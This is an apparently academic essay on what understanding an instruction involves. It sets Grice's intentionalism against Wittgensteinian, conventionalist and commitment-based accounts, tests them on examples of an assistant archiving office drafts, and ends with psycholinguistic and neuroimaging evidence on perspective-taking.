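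The appeal to custom offers an answer to Grice's example of the tail coat. There is no custom of using tail coats to announce dances, so an onlooker who expects no dance hasn't misread the coat. Wittgenstein also distinguishes what a speaker orders from what the speaker's words bring about. If I say "Milk me sugar" and you stare at me open-mouthed, I haven't ordered you to stare, even if I wanted you to. Grice could agree, since you might stare without recognising what I wanted, but Wittgenstein's explanation is that this combination of words has no use in the language.

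### Do intentions need interpreting?

Suppose the assistant recovers the user's communicative intention, which is that the old drafts go into the archive. The assistant still has to know what would count as putting them there. The recovered intention also has to be applied, and if applying it required an interpretation, the regress would start again. So understanding orders must involve more than recovering intentions.

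An intentionalist can reply that premise (3) doesn't apply to intentions, because they aren't expressions. You might take a drawing of an arrow in two ways, but if I intend you to go left, I don't have to work out which way my own intention points. This seems a fair reply about the speaker. However, the assistant has only a thought about the user's intention, not the intention itself. The intentionalist will presumably say that thoughts don't need interpreting either. But then it is hard to see why the assistant couldn't go straight from the sentence to a thought about the drafts, without any thought about the user in between.

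The regress therefore removes one motive for intentionalism without refuting it. That motive is the idea that words are lifeless until a hearer connects them with a speaker's mind. Wittgenstein still allows for guessing at intentions in particular cases. His objector claims that a pupil who learns from examples has to guess what the teacher intends. Wittgenstein replies that this would mean several interpretations came to the pupil's mind and he chose one, in which case he could ask. An assistant who wonders which of two folders the user means is in that position, but already understands what archiving either would involve.

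### The pupil who goes wrong

Remark 185 describes a hard case for an account based on training and custom. A teacher has trained a pupil to write series of numbers in response to orders such as "+1" and "+2", and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil says that he went on in the same way, and repeating the old examples doesn't help. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes "+2" in the way we would take an order to start with steps of 2 and make the steps larger by 2 after every thousand.

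The pupil has misunderstood this order, even if his training was perfect, he passed every test, and he is now reacting as he was trained to react. Understanding an order must therefore involve more than reacting as one was trained to. The pupil's feeling that he is going on in the same way doesn't make him right either. Wittgenstein says that somebody told to bring a yellow flower can't justify their choice by saying that the flower gave them a feeling of satisfaction, because they weren't told to bring a flower that gave them that feeling.

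The intentionalist's obvious explanation is that the teacher meant 1002. Wittgenstein agrees that she did, even if she never thought of that number. But he takes this to mean roughly that if somebody had asked her what comes after 1000, she would have said 1002. He compares it to saying that she would have jumped in if the pupil had fallen into the water. What she meant at this step depends on abilities she acquired through her own training, so it doesn't independently explain why 1002 is right.

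Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) draws a sceptical conclusion from such cases. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your answers so far fit addition, but they also fit a function that gives the sum for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. Kripke argues that nothing in your past answers, your mental images or your dispositions makes it a fact that you meant addition. On his reading, Wittgenstein accepts this but holds that we may still *say* somebody means addition when their answers agree with ours often enough, though we can't say it of a person considered in isolation. The pupil's teachers may therefore call 1004 wrong because it isn't the answer they are inclined to give. Kripke denies that this defines the right answer as whatever most people say, but on his reading there is no further fact that makes 1002 right.

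In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984), John McDowell argues that Kripke mistakes a reductio ad absurdum for a conclusion. Wittgenstein states the paradox that every course of action can be made to accord with a rule, but immediately says that it rests on a misunderstanding, because there is a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation. McDowell also objects that if correctness came down to agreement, a community as a whole could never go wrong, and an order would no longer require anything of anyone. He thinks training brings people into a custom, and those who share it can hear what an order requires without interpreting it. The answer 1002 is right because the order was to add 2. There could be no such order unless people generally agreed, but their agreement doesn't make the answer right. The pupil passed his tests but never came to share the custom.

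The text seems to support McDowell. When the objector asks whether human agreement decides what is true, Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life", not in opinions. But McDowell can't explain why this pupil came to hear a different order after the same training as everyone else. Wittgenstein thinks that such explanations run out, and that at some point he can only say, "This is simply what I do." On both readings, a pupil can follow the order without any hypothesis about what the teacher intends. The readings differ on whether the order determines the right response before anybody has responded.

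### Was Wittgenstein an intentionalist?

Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Wittgenstein as a Gricean intentionalist*, thinks that most readers have misunderstood the regress. He reads it as an objection to the theory that to intend something by an expression is to add another expression to it. If that theory leads to a regress, intentions must be something other than expressions. He suggests that they are standing states, like your belief that houses exist, which you hold even when you aren't thinking about houses. A teacher can therefore mean a pupil to write 4302 after 4300 without having thought of either number. Unnsteinsson concludes that Wittgenstein accepted the basic tenets of Grice's view: the speaker's intention fixes the content of an utterance, and use and context only help hearers work out that content.

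Unnsteinsson's best evidence comes from remarks Wittgenstein wrote in 1947 and 1948, after he had largely finished the main part of the *Investigations*. In one, Wittgenstein imagines saying "Bank!" to remind somebody to go to the bank, and writes that the important thing is that we intend something by the word, in this case one of its meanings and not the other. Another remark concerns "I'm in pain" said as information and not as a natural cry. Wittgenstein says that describing it this way characterises the speaker's intention, since the speaker might want somebody to react in a certain way. Unnsteinsson compares this with Grice's distinction between the meaning of spots and the meaning of words.

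These remarks show that Wittgenstein was willing to explain some things by intentions, but they don't amount to Grice's view. In the first, the speaker's intention selects one of two meanings that "bank" already has. The second mentions wanting a reaction, which resembles Grice's first clause, but it doesn't require the hearer to recognise what the speaker wants or to react because of that recognition. Unnsteinsson also quotes an earlier passage in which the intention "seems to interpret, to give the final interpretation". This is weak evidence that Wittgenstein thought intentions really do give the final interpretation, because he often describes how things seem in order to question it.

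Some evidence also supports the other side. In remark 190, Wittgenstein says that the criterion for how somebody means a formula is, for example, how we always use it and how we learn to use it. In the closing remarks, the criterion for whether a teacher meant a particular step is similarly that she has mastered the technique and taught it in the usual way. Unnsteinsson himself cites the remark that nobody could intend to play chess if the technique of the game didn't exist. On the Gricean account of what expressions mean in a language, as Unnsteinsson describes it, customs are simply generalisations about what speakers intend. They can't be if intentions depend on customs in this way.

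Unnsteinsson adds that hearers immediately understand the speaker's intention. But the remarks he quotes to show that Wittgenstein was an intentionalist are about speakers. Even if they show that intentions fix content, they don't show how B understands "Slab!"

### Orders as commitments

Wittgenstein relies on custom to make 1004 a mistake, but says little about how a custom sets a standard. Robert Brandom takes up this question in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He accepts the regress and concludes that some standards of correctness must be implicit in what people do before anyone states them as rules. He thinks regular behaviour isn't enough, since any finite stretch of it fits many regularities, including the pupil's. People also have to *treat* one another's actions as correct or incorrect, for example by correcting mistakes.

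Brandom describes conversation as keeping score, with each participant tracking what everyone, including themselves, is committed and entitled to. He works this out mainly for assertions. If you assert that the drafts are in the archive, you are committed to what follows from this and to defending it if challenged, and others may rely on your word. Orders also fit naturally into this scheme. When a user with the right authority says "Archive the old drafts", the assistant becomes committed to archiving them. Understanding the order means knowing that it changes the score in this way, and the assistant can know this and still refuse. A line in one of the drafts that says "Delete every file in this folder" has no authority behind it, so it leaves the score unchanged, although the assistant knows how the line would have changed the score if the user had said it.

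Bart Geurts also treats communication as sharing commitments, but on his account an order primarily commits the *speaker*. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, sets out the theory before criticising it. Geurts writes C<sub>a,b</sub>*p* for a's commitment to b to act in a way consistent with the truth of the proposition *p*. Commitment is a social relation, not a mental state, so people can have commitments without suspecting it. Some commitments are *telic*, meaning that *p* is a goal. Someone who gives an order undertakes a telic commitment to the other person's doing what is ordered. So if *p* is that the assistant archives the old drafts, the user's instruction commits the user to *p* as a goal. The instruction succeeds only if the assistant accepts it, and so becomes committed to the user to act on the user's commitment (C<sub>b,a</sub>C<sub>a,b</sub>*p*).

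This acceptance isn't yet a commitment to archive anything, so the theory can distinguish understanding an order from agreeing to obey it. But it seems to leave out the demand that an order makes on its hearer. Brandom's scheme includes this demand, as does Paul Portner's proposal, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), that the defining purpose of a command is to add an item to a to-do list.

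Harris argues that commitments can't guide anyone who is unaware of them. Suppose the user tells the assistant to keep a file, but through a shared delusion both come to believe that the order was to delete it. As far as Harris can tell, the original commitment could survive on Geurts's theory, but the assistant will delete the file. This is a good objection to leaving mental states out altogether, but it shows only that the assistant must have some belief about what the user has ordered, which need not be a belief about what the user intends. The assistant may not even need the concept of a commitment. Scarafone, who develops Geurts's ideas, argues that people can act in light of shared commitments without knowing that they are doing so, just as they can learn to play a game before they know its rules.

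Harris also asks what makes a commitment telic. Geurts argues that goals don't have to be psychological, since even bacteria have them. Harris answers that bacteria have goals only in the sense that their activities have biological functions, and that even Millikan doesn't explain every speech act by functions. He would derive commitments from intentions instead. Suppose we are baking a cake together, and I tell you to cream the butter while secretly planning to do it first. I have intentionally made our plans conflict, although we both intend them to fit together, and you can blame me for this. The explanation is convincing where people share a plan, but less so for the department head who doesn't care whether anyone acts on the monthly reminder. If the head then complained that people had archived their drafts, those people could fairly point to the reminder, whatever the head had intended.

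The pupil is a bigger problem for Geurts than for Brandom. On Geurts's theory, the teacher is committed to the pupil's adding 2, but Geurts takes for granted that adding 2 after 1000 gives 1002. Brandom tries to explain this too, by how people correct and challenge one another. But each participant keeps their own score, and no score is automatically right, not even the majority's. The teacher counts 1004 as a mistake and the pupil doesn't. If the pupil rejects every correction, Brandom's account can describe their disagreement, but it has no neutral scorekeeper to settle it.

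### An order nobody has given before

The builders' first language leaves no room for new orders. If A called "Arch!", B would not know what to do. Wittgenstein then adds letters that serve as numerals, the word "there" with a pointing gesture, and colour samples. When A shows a colour sample, says "d—slab—there" and points, B takes one slab of that colour for each letter up to "d" and carries the four slabs to where A points. Even if B has never heard "c—beam—there", he will bring three beams, because he has learnt how to use each word and not just a list of orders. Wittgenstein distinguishes teaching that is meant to apply only to the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them.

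A newcomer to the office can follow "Archive every draft that the treasurer's cousin has annotated in green" in the same way. "Archive the meeting" is harder if the office has only ever archived files. The newcomer might file the minutes, store the recording, or remove the meeting from the calendar. On Kripke's reading, the newcomer has no established response to match, so the choice is right only in so far as colleagues would be inclined to do the same. McDowell can say that the order already requires one of these actions, if people who share the office's practices would hear it that way. On Brandom's account, colleagues may score the newcomer's choice differently from one another until somebody corrects it and the others accept the correction.

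The newcomer's position in the office can settle much of this. Hertzberg gives the example of "The new refrigerators will be arriving tomorrow". A worker in the shop may have to clear a space, a customer may decide to come back, and a gangster's underling may start preparing a robbery. If a stranger said it to you in the street, you might wonder mainly why she was telling you this, rather than which refrigerators she meant. So if the newcomer's job is to keep the minutes, "Archive the meeting" will naturally mean filing them, and the newcomer doesn't have to guess what this particular user has in mind.

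Knowledge of the subject helps too. The *Investigations* opens with a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples", opens a drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart, and takes out an apple of that colour for each number up to five. Unnsteinsson objects that real shopkeepers don't work like this, and wouldn't hand over oranges if the drawer contained nothing else. He is right, but a shopkeeper who knows about fruit can avoid that mistake without knowing what is in the customer's mind.

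If the newcomer looks after both the minutes and the recordings, neither the job nor the office's customs will settle which of them the order was about. Wittgenstein would presumably advise the newcomer to ask. But a user who replies "I meant the minutes" seems to be reporting something that was already true when the newcomer first heard the order. Wittgenstein can accept this, in the sense that the user would have given the same answer if asked earlier. That is still a fact about this user on this occasion, and the newcomer's training didn't supply it.

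## Ambiguous and incomplete instructions as the main objection

A user who says "I meant the minutes" settles something that English, the customs of the office and the newcomer's training had all left open. Most instructions leave something open in this way. Suppose an office has two folders of old drafts, one for the budget and one for the annual report. Two users could type "Archive the old drafts" on the same morning and give different instructions, because they have different folders in mind. They use the same words, with the same history, in the same practice. Only their intentions seem to differ, so an assistant who ignores intentions apparently can't tell the two instructions apart.

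The objection applies to all four alternatives to Grice's view. Convention, function, perception and trained use may each explain how an assistant knows that some old drafts are to go into an archive, but the assistant has to move particular files. (Some philosophers argue on similar grounds that language models' outputs are meaningless, since a model has no intentions to settle what its ambiguous words mean.)

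### What settles the answer and how the assistant finds it

The objection combines two claims: that the user's intention determines which drafts the instruction is about, and that the assistant must represent that intention to find them. The first doesn't entail the second, as Viebahn's intentionalism illustrates. Devitt (2021), in *Overlooking Conventions*, assigns the first to the metaphysics of meaning and the second to the epistemology of interpretation, and complains that writers on language confuse the two almost everywhere. He argues that a hearer's inferences can't make up the difference when the conventional meaning of a sentence falls short of what a speaker says, though many of these writers think they do. If the words leave open which drafts the user is talking about, what the user has in mind settles it, and the assistant's inferences are only an attempt to find out what that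 is.

Devitt therefore accepts that something in the speaker's mind fills the gap, but he denies that it has to be a communicative intention. He holds that to mean something is to express a thought, whether or not the speaker intends to communicate it. This seems right, since someone who writes "archive the old drafts" on a private to-do list has particular drafts in mind without intending anyone to recognise this.

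In *Predelli and García-Carpintero on Literal Meaning*, Recanati (2006) holds that we need to appeal to speakers' intentions to say what most words like "that" refer to on a given occasion. But he thinks hearers normally work out what the word refers to without reasoning about those intentions.

The second claim also looks weaker once we ask what evidence the assistant has. If nothing the user has said or done favours either folder, even an expert mindreader can't tell which one the user means, and should ask. If the budget folder is open on a screen they share, a mindreader will choose the budget drafts, but so will an assistant who goes by what comes to mind first, as Recanati describes. Mindreading makes a difference only when considering what the user knows, believes or wants changes which answer the evidence supports.

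### An unstated place and an unstated group

Jacob follows Recanati in listing kinds of expression that seem to require knowledge of the speaker's mind. One is a sentence about the weather that doesn't mention a place. Someone in Paris who says "It is raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago. Similarly, a user in Paris could phone an assistant in London and say, "Tell me if it's raining."

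For an intentionalist, the relevant place is the one the user has in mind. Neale develops this idea by supposing that such sentences contain unpronounced expressions, and that referring to something with an expression requires an intention about that expression. Harris (2017) explains in *Speaker Reference and Cognitive Architecture* that Neale himself sees a problem with this. Most people don't know that unpronounced expressions exist, so they don't seem to have intentions about them. This is a problem for one version of intentionalism but not for the general idea, because the user can want to know about the weather in London without having any views about unpronounced expressions.

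Millikan's alternative begins with natural signs. Jacob explains that the same tracks can be a sign of quail in one area and of pheasants in the next, and an animal can learn which area it is in without representing anybody's mind. Millikan argues in *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs* that understanding words likewise mainly means tracking their domain, or working out which family of earlier uses the speaker's words come from. For example, people who ask on the phone whether it is raining are usually asking about the other person's weather, because they can see their own. An assistant in London who has learned this pattern will look out of the window there to answer a caller who is elsewhere.

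Jacob allows that Millikan might be right if the sentence could only concern the place where someone says it, but he points out that it can concern a place far away. If the user and the assistant have just discussed the user's flight to Chicago, the assistant should probably check the weather there. But the topic of a phone call is as public as the tracks in the wood. Jacob's example shows that no simple rule connects the sentence with a place, but it doesn't show that the assistant has to think about the user's mind.

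Jacob's second example is "Everyone is asleep", which is normally about the people in some household, not everyone in the universe. He thinks the relevant group is the one the speaker has in mind. Suppose you are in a holiday house at six in the morning, before a long walk, and somebody tells you, "Wake everyone." You wake the people who are going on the walk and let the baby sleep.

Christopher Gauker would explain this without appealing to the speaker's intention. In *Utterance Interpretation and Actual Intentions*, Leth (2019) counts him among the anti-intentionalists, who think that what is publicly available to the hearer determines what an utterance means. In Gauker's version, the context depends on the goals of the conversation and the surrounding facts, never on what the speaker has in mind. The goal here is to get the walkers out of the house on time, so "everyone" covers the walkers.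 You may know this goal simply as the plan everybody made at dinner.

This works well for the walkers, but there must be a limit to how far goals can correct a speaker's words. Suppose the user says that all the old drafts should go, and means all of them, but has forgotten that the chair plans to show one at the meeting. If the goal of a successful meeting restricted "all the old drafts", the instruction would never have covered the chair's draft, and an assistant who archived it would have misunderstood. But it seems that the assistant understood the instruction, and that the user gave one that didn't serve their own purpose. Gauker needs a way to let goals narrow "everyone" without letting them correct every mistake, and an obvious way is to appeal to what the speaker had in mind.

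### "John's book" and "the old drafts"

Possessives leave even more unspecified. Jacob points out that "John's book" could be the book John wrote, read, bought, sold, lost or gave to the speaker, among others. He concludes that the hearer won't understand unless they form a hypothesis about which relation the speaker has in mind. This is too strong for an instruction like "Bring John's book." If John has left one book on the table, you can bring it without deciding whether it is his because he owns it or because he was reading it, and the speaker may not have decided either.

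When there are several books, the hearer needs some way of choosing. Recanati calls this kind of gap-filling *saturation*, because the grammar of the possessive in "John's book" requires some relation between John and the book. He contrasts it with *modulation*, in which hearers adjust the meaning of a word although nothing in the sentence requires it, as when a waiter uses "the ham sandwich" for the customer who ordered one. In Recanati's view, both can happen by association. If you have just been admiring John's new novel, the book he wrote will come to mind first, and you will bring that one.

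Una Stojnić, partly in joint work with Lepore and Stone, gives conventions a larger role. On her account, a context-sensitive expression refers to the most prominent candidate that fits it, and linguistic conventions govern how pointing and the connections between sentences make candidates prominent. Suppose someone says, "John's novel came out today. Bring John's book." The connection between the sentences makes the novel prominent. If the first sentence had been "John is stuck in hospital with nothing to read", you would bring the book on his bedside table. Devitt reports that Lepore and Stone similarly argue in *Imagination and Convention* (2015) that the rules of language cover much that other theorists have left to inferences about speakers.

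These conventions are useful only if the hearer can tell how the sentences are connected. Gasparri and Murez compare "Max fell. Susan helped him" with "Max fell. Susan pushed him." We take the first to report two events in order, and the second to explain why Max fell. The grammar is the same in both, so we seem to rely on our knowledge that pushing people makes them fall. Conventions of discourse turn an incomplete instruction into an ambiguous one, and the hearer still needs a way to resolve the ambiguity, though knowledge of falls, hospitals and novels will often be enough.

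Gradable adjectives like "old" raise a different problem. If the user's intention determines how old a draft must be, the user should have a cut-off in mind, but hardly anyone who types "the old drafts" has decided between four weeks and five. Schiffer (2017), in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning*, argues that Grice's programme can't accommodate this vagueness, though he thinks every rival programme has the same problem. The vagueness matters less for following instructions than for a theory of meaning, because an assistant who archives every draft over four weeks old and one who archives every draft over five may both have done what the user asked. When a draft is a borderline case, the user may have no intention about it to recover, so mindreading won't help.

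Devitt's approach suggests that "old" may often need no cut-off. He treats a regular use of a word to mean something as evidence of a convention, even if that meaning began as an extension of another. People regularly call a thing old because something has replaced it, as with an old address. If this is a second conventional meaning, yesterday's draft is old as soon as this morning's version replaces it. For Devitt, what the user had in mind still determines which meaning is the right one. Conventions reduce the number of meanings the assistant has to consider, and it can often choose between them by knowing that people who use drafts usually care more about whether a draft is current than about its age.

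### Requests that look like questions

"Can you open the window?" is literally a question about an ability. On Grice's account, the hearer sees that the speaker can hardly doubt that ability and infers that the question must be a request. Recanati is closer to Grice here than he is on possessives. In *Primary pragmatic processes* (2003), he treats the secondary process needed to understand an indirect request as a real inference. Normal hearers are aware of both what the speaker said and what they implied.

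But people use "Can you …?" to make requests so often that hearers may no longer need the inference. Devitt makes a similar point about metaphors, which can become ordinary meanings through repeated use even though anyone could still derive the new meaning from the old one. So being able to derive a request from a question about ability doesn't show that we do. Devitt thinks that anyone who explains a regular use by such a derivation has to show that the derivation is active in people's thinking.

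Lepore and Stone mention that using the familiar wording may be a routine rather than a convention in Lewis's sense. A family may likewise sit in the same places at every meal, although nobody would mind if they changed. The distinction makes little difference to the hearer. Someone who has learned the routine can respond to "Can you open the window?" by opening it, without first wondering why anybody would ask about their abilities. The setting can also show when the routine doesn't apply. A physiotherapist who asks a patient with an injured shoulder the same question probably wants to know the answer.

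Hints are much harder to explain by routine. Mazzone, in *Schemata and Associative Processes in Pragmatics*, proposes that associations based on regularities in our surroundings are structured enough to produce the effects of inference without real inference. This could explain how an assistant responds to "The old drafts are still in the folder" if similar remarks have often led to tidying up. But suppose the user says, for the first time, "The projector shows whatever is in that folder." An assistant who shares the user's aims might archive the drafts, but they would then be acting on useful information, as they might after reading it in the projector's manual. To recognise the remark as a *request*, the assistant seems to need some idea of why the user made it.

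### Inferences about the world and inferences about the speaker

Gasparri and Murez use the role of context to argue against Brogaard's view that we perceive what speakers mean. Their argument, which they call the Objection from Context, is roughly:

1. If the perceptual view is true, understanding what someone means by an utterance doesn't typically involve inference.
2. Understanding what someone means typically requires sensitivity to context.
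3. Sensitivity to context of this kind typically involves inference.
4. So the perceptual view is false.

One of their examples easily becomes an instruction. Suppose somebody tells you, "John has invited Mark to dinner. Help him clean the house." You will help John. If the second sentence had been "Help him choose a gift", you would have helped Mark. Your choice depends on knowing that hosts clean and guests bring gifts.

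Brogaard rejects the third premise because she thinks background knowledge shapes what we hear without serving as a premise in an inference. Gasparri and Murez agree that context can influence hearing. For example, when noise obscures the last word of "Lois had to read lips because she was deaf", expectations about the word help the brain complete the sound. But Gasparri and Murez give two reasons to think that choosing between John and Mark is inference.

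One reason is that we understand such sentences the first time we meet them, before we could have formed an association between these particular words and the right person. The other is that our interpretation responds to reasons. If thinking of lemons always makes you think of Mars, learning that they are unrelated won't break the habit. But if you learned that guests in John's village always clean the host's house, you would at once consider helping Mark instead. The interpretation also changes with the evidence, unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even when you know the lines are the same length.

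Recanati could answer that the first sentence activates a *frame*, a stored pattern for dinner invitations with roles for a host and a guest. The second sentence then fits one role better than the other. Gasparri and Murez accept that we use frames but think they are an efficient way of making inferences. Part of this disagreement is about what to call an inference. Brogaard requires that a person could at least become conscious of it, whereas Gasparri and Murez require only that the person's states be connected by rules and respond to reasons. Gasparri and Murez seem right that the process is more flexible than perception usually is, so their objection seriously weakens Brogaard's view.

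But it doesn't show that hearers recover intentions. The inference about John and Mark has premises about hosts and guests but none about the person who gave the instruction. Gasparri and Murez themselves allow that hearers who use frames may not need to represent mental states, and they take no position on whether understanding typically involves a specialised capacity for mindreading.

In 2019 they also illustrated their claim that associations can achieve little by citing computer programs' poor performance on *Winograd schemas*, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. Language models now resolve such pronouns very well, so the illustration no longer supports the claim. But success alone doesn't show whether the models rely on association or on something more like inference.

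Their best example of a hearer who needs to consider the speaker comes from Carston. A colleague tells you, "Bob is back from sabbatical." To make this an instruction, we can add, "Send him the minutes." You know two professors called Bob, a close friend you saw recently and a distant acquaintance. Your friend comes to mind more easily, and both would fit a frame about universities, but you know that your colleague has only met the acquaintance, so you send the minutes to the acquaintance.

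Association could explain the original case, since you may link this colleague with the second Bob because you have seen them together, but it fails in a slightly different case. Suppose your colleague often has lunch with your friend but knows him only as Professor Hughes, and has heard of the other Bob without ever meeting him. Association now favours your friend, who is the wrong choice. To choose correctly, you have to take into account that your colleague doesn't know your friend's first name.

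### When pointing and intention disagree

David Kaplan invented a well-known case in which a speaker's gesture and intention conflict. Without turning to look, the speaker points to the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. He doesn't know that somebody has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president.

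In a version with an instruction, an office keeps old drafts in a tray on the left and old invoices in a tray on the right, and both are due to be archived eventually. One morning, a cleaner swaps the trays. Without looking, the user then points to the left and says, "Archive those." The user has the drafts in mind but is pointing at the invoices. The accounts differ about an assistant who didn't see the swap and archives the invoices.

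| Account | What "those" refers to | Did the assistant understand? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionalism based on what the user has in mind | The drafts | No |
| Intentionalism that gives priority to the user's intention to refer to whatever is at the end of the gesture | The invoices | Yes |
| Public cues, including conventions for pointing | The invoices | Yes |
| Millikan's tracking of domains | The usual process leads to the invoices | The usual process has failed because the user is confused |
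| Gauker's goals of the conversation | The invoices, unless the conversation was about drafts | Yes, unless it was about drafts |

Leth objects that intentionalists who prefer the intention behind the gesture haven't explained why that intention should count rather than the other. Leth would also drop the question in the middle column. A hearer who wants to go along with whatever the speaker wanted to say can ask. A hearer may instead want to hold the speaker responsible for what the hearer reasonably took them to mean. Neither purpose requires a further fact about what "those" really referred to.

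Leth even denies that hearers who ask for clarification are trying to discover the speaker's original intention. When somebody says single beds are "awfully thin" and a listener asks, "You mean narrow?", Leth thinks the listener is proposing an interpretation for the speaker to accept. Leth's evidence is that hearers rarely check whether the answer matches what the speaker had in mind earlier.

This describes many conversations well, and it explains why we wouldn't blame the assistant for archiving the invoices. But acceptance isn't always enough when the speaker wants something done. Suppose the assistant asks, "The ones on the left?" and the user, still not looking, says yes. The user has accepted the interpretation, but when the user finds the invoices in the archive, both will agree there was a mix-up. To explain what went wrong, we have to mention what the user had in mind.

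Now suppose the assistant saw the cleaner swap the trays, and knows that the user didn't. A sensible assistant will archive the drafts, or at least ask. Following the gesture alone would mean archiving the invoices, and the office's routines don't help, since both trays are due for archiving. Going by where things usually are would give the right answer here, but the wrong one if the user had watched the swap too, because the right answer depends on where the user *believes* the drafts are.

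Most of the earlier instructions have versions that depend on the speaker's beliefs in the same way.

| Instruction | What can settle the ordinary case | A version that depends on what the speaker believes |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me if it's raining" | The usual pattern of such calls, or the topic of this one (Millikan) | The user's meeting has moved from Chicago to Boston, and only the assistant has heard |
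| "Wake everyone" | The plan for the morning (Gauker) | The speaker has mixed up the days and thinks that only the children have to get up |
| "Bring John's book" | The book that comes to mind first (Recanati), or the previous sentence (Stojnić) | The speaker wrongly thinks that John wrote a novel that is actually by Jane |
| "Archive the old drafts" | Which drafts newer versions have replaced (Devitt's conventional meanings) | The user doesn't know that a new version arrived last night, and still thinks of the previous one as current |
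| "Can you open the window?" | A familiar routine (Lepore and Stone) | The speaker has heard, wrongly, that you have hurt your arm, and may really be asking |

An opponent of mindreading could add a rule for each of these cases, such as going by the last place where the user saw the drafts. But people also form beliefs by listening to others, misreading messages and drawing conclusions. To handle all of these, including new combinations, an assistant would need rules connecting everything the user might have learned with everything the user might then say. Following those rules would differ little from representing what the user believes.

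This is still less than Grice required. The assistant who saw the swap has to work out where the user thinks the drafts are, but can then go straight to the drafts, without considering whether the user intends anyone to recognise an intention. New hints may require more, as when the user says that the projector shows whatever is in the folder. The assistant can recognise this as a request only by seeing that the user wants the drafts moved and made the remark to let the assistant know.

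## Evidence from children, autistic people, adults and animals

An assistant who has watched a cleaner swap two trays has to work out which one the user means. Psychologists have put people in a similar position since the 1990s. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Keysar, Barr and colleagues seated a volunteer and a "director" on opposite sides of a stand with 16 compartments. The director, who secretly worked for the researchers, told the volunteer which objects to move. Panels on the director's side hid a few compartments from him. In one arrangement, the volunteer could see three candles, but the director could not see the smallest. So when the director asked for "the small candle", he could only have meant the smaller of the two he could see.

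### Reaching for the wrong candle

The 20 volunteers reached for the hidden object in 23% of trials like this one, and usually went on to move it. Nobody reached for it when it didn't fit the description, for example when it was a toy monkey. In a second experiment, 40 volunteers helped to hide the objects, so they knew what the director couldn't see, but they still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials. In the first experiment, volunteers also looked at the hidden candidate more than half a second before the right one, on average, and its presence delayed their final choice by about 1.4 seconds.

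Keysar and colleagues conclude that adults sometimes interpret an instruction from their own point of view, then correct themselves using what they know about the speaker's. They leave open whether this knowledge also has some influence from the start. It probably does, because in the five seconds before the crucial instruction, volunteers looked more often at objects that both they and the speaker could see. But once they heard the instruction, they also searched among the objects hidden from the speaker.

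The script may have caused some of the errors. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, point out that a director who knows there are hidden objects has a reason to give fuller descriptions, and they found that ordinary speakers do so. They then repeated a 2003 version of the task, in which listeners had tried to move the hidden object on 30% of the crucial trials, with 116 pairs of participants who communicated by typing. When directors had to send the original wording, listeners chose the hidden object 51% of the time. When directors chose their own words, listeners did so 20% of the time.

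This suggests that listeners usually rely largely on speakers to describe things clearly. When speakers do, a listener can go by the words and the visible objects and will seldom go wrong. Listeners' error rate also fell with practice, from 43% on the first crucial trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues take this to mean that listeners learned to put more effort into considering the director's perspective. However, listeners also got feedback when they made a mistake, so some may have learned only to avoid the covered compartments.

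Other experiments have found that listeners use the speaker's view very early. In *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference* (Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, 2008), listeners could see more than one big object that had a smaller counterpart. According to *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, a listener who heard "Pick up the big …" disregarded a big box if the speaker couldn't see the small box beside it, because somebody who can see only one box would just call it "the box". Listeners did this from the earliest moments, rather than only after making a mistake.

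Two habits could produce this result without any reasoning about the director's choice of words. Listeners could search only among the objects that both people can see, and expect "big" to describe something that has a smaller counterpart among them. They would need to register what is in the director's line of sight, but not what the director intends.

Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, argues that people can do some versions of the task perfectly by ignoring the compartments that the director can't see into, without thinking any further about the director's mind. This would be easy in the experiment by Brilmayer, Georgis and Schumacher (2026), described in *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction*. Their stand held pairs of identical objects, with one of each pair hidden from the director, and the 26 adults whose data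 they analysed paid little attention to the hidden duplicates. Brilmayer and colleagues report that researchers now generally accept that the timing of perspective-taking varies with the task, the context, the listener's culture and how much attention the listener can spare.

So the director task doesn't measure mindreading very directly. People who fail may have considered the director's view but been unable to ignore a tempting candle, and people who succeed may have considered only the panels.

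### Language and mindreading in the brain

If understanding a sentence always involved working out somebody's intentions, we might expect the parts of the brain that process sentences to take part in mindreading, or at least to work alongside the parts that do. Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, tested the first possibility by scanning 151 people. The language network, a set of areas mostly in the left hemisphere that respond to words and sentences, responded more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about out-of-date photographs. This could reflect mindreading, but Shain and colleagues found that differences in the stories' language explained 84% of the effect. When people watched a Pixar short without dialogue, the areas associated with mindreading responded to the characters' mental states,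 but the language network did not.

*Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* bears more closely on whether the two networks have to work together. Its 43 participants heard stories and dialogues about people's thoughts, watched silent films about them, or listened to an expository text that didn't mention them. The mindreading network tracked the stories and films closely, but the expository text only weakly. This is some evidence against the claim that hearers use general mindreading whenever they understand speech, since an expository text also has an author with communicative intentions. The separation may begin early, since a study reported in Neuroscience News' *Language and Empathy Have Distinct Origins in the Developing Brain* found non-overlapping areas for language and mindreading in children as young as three.

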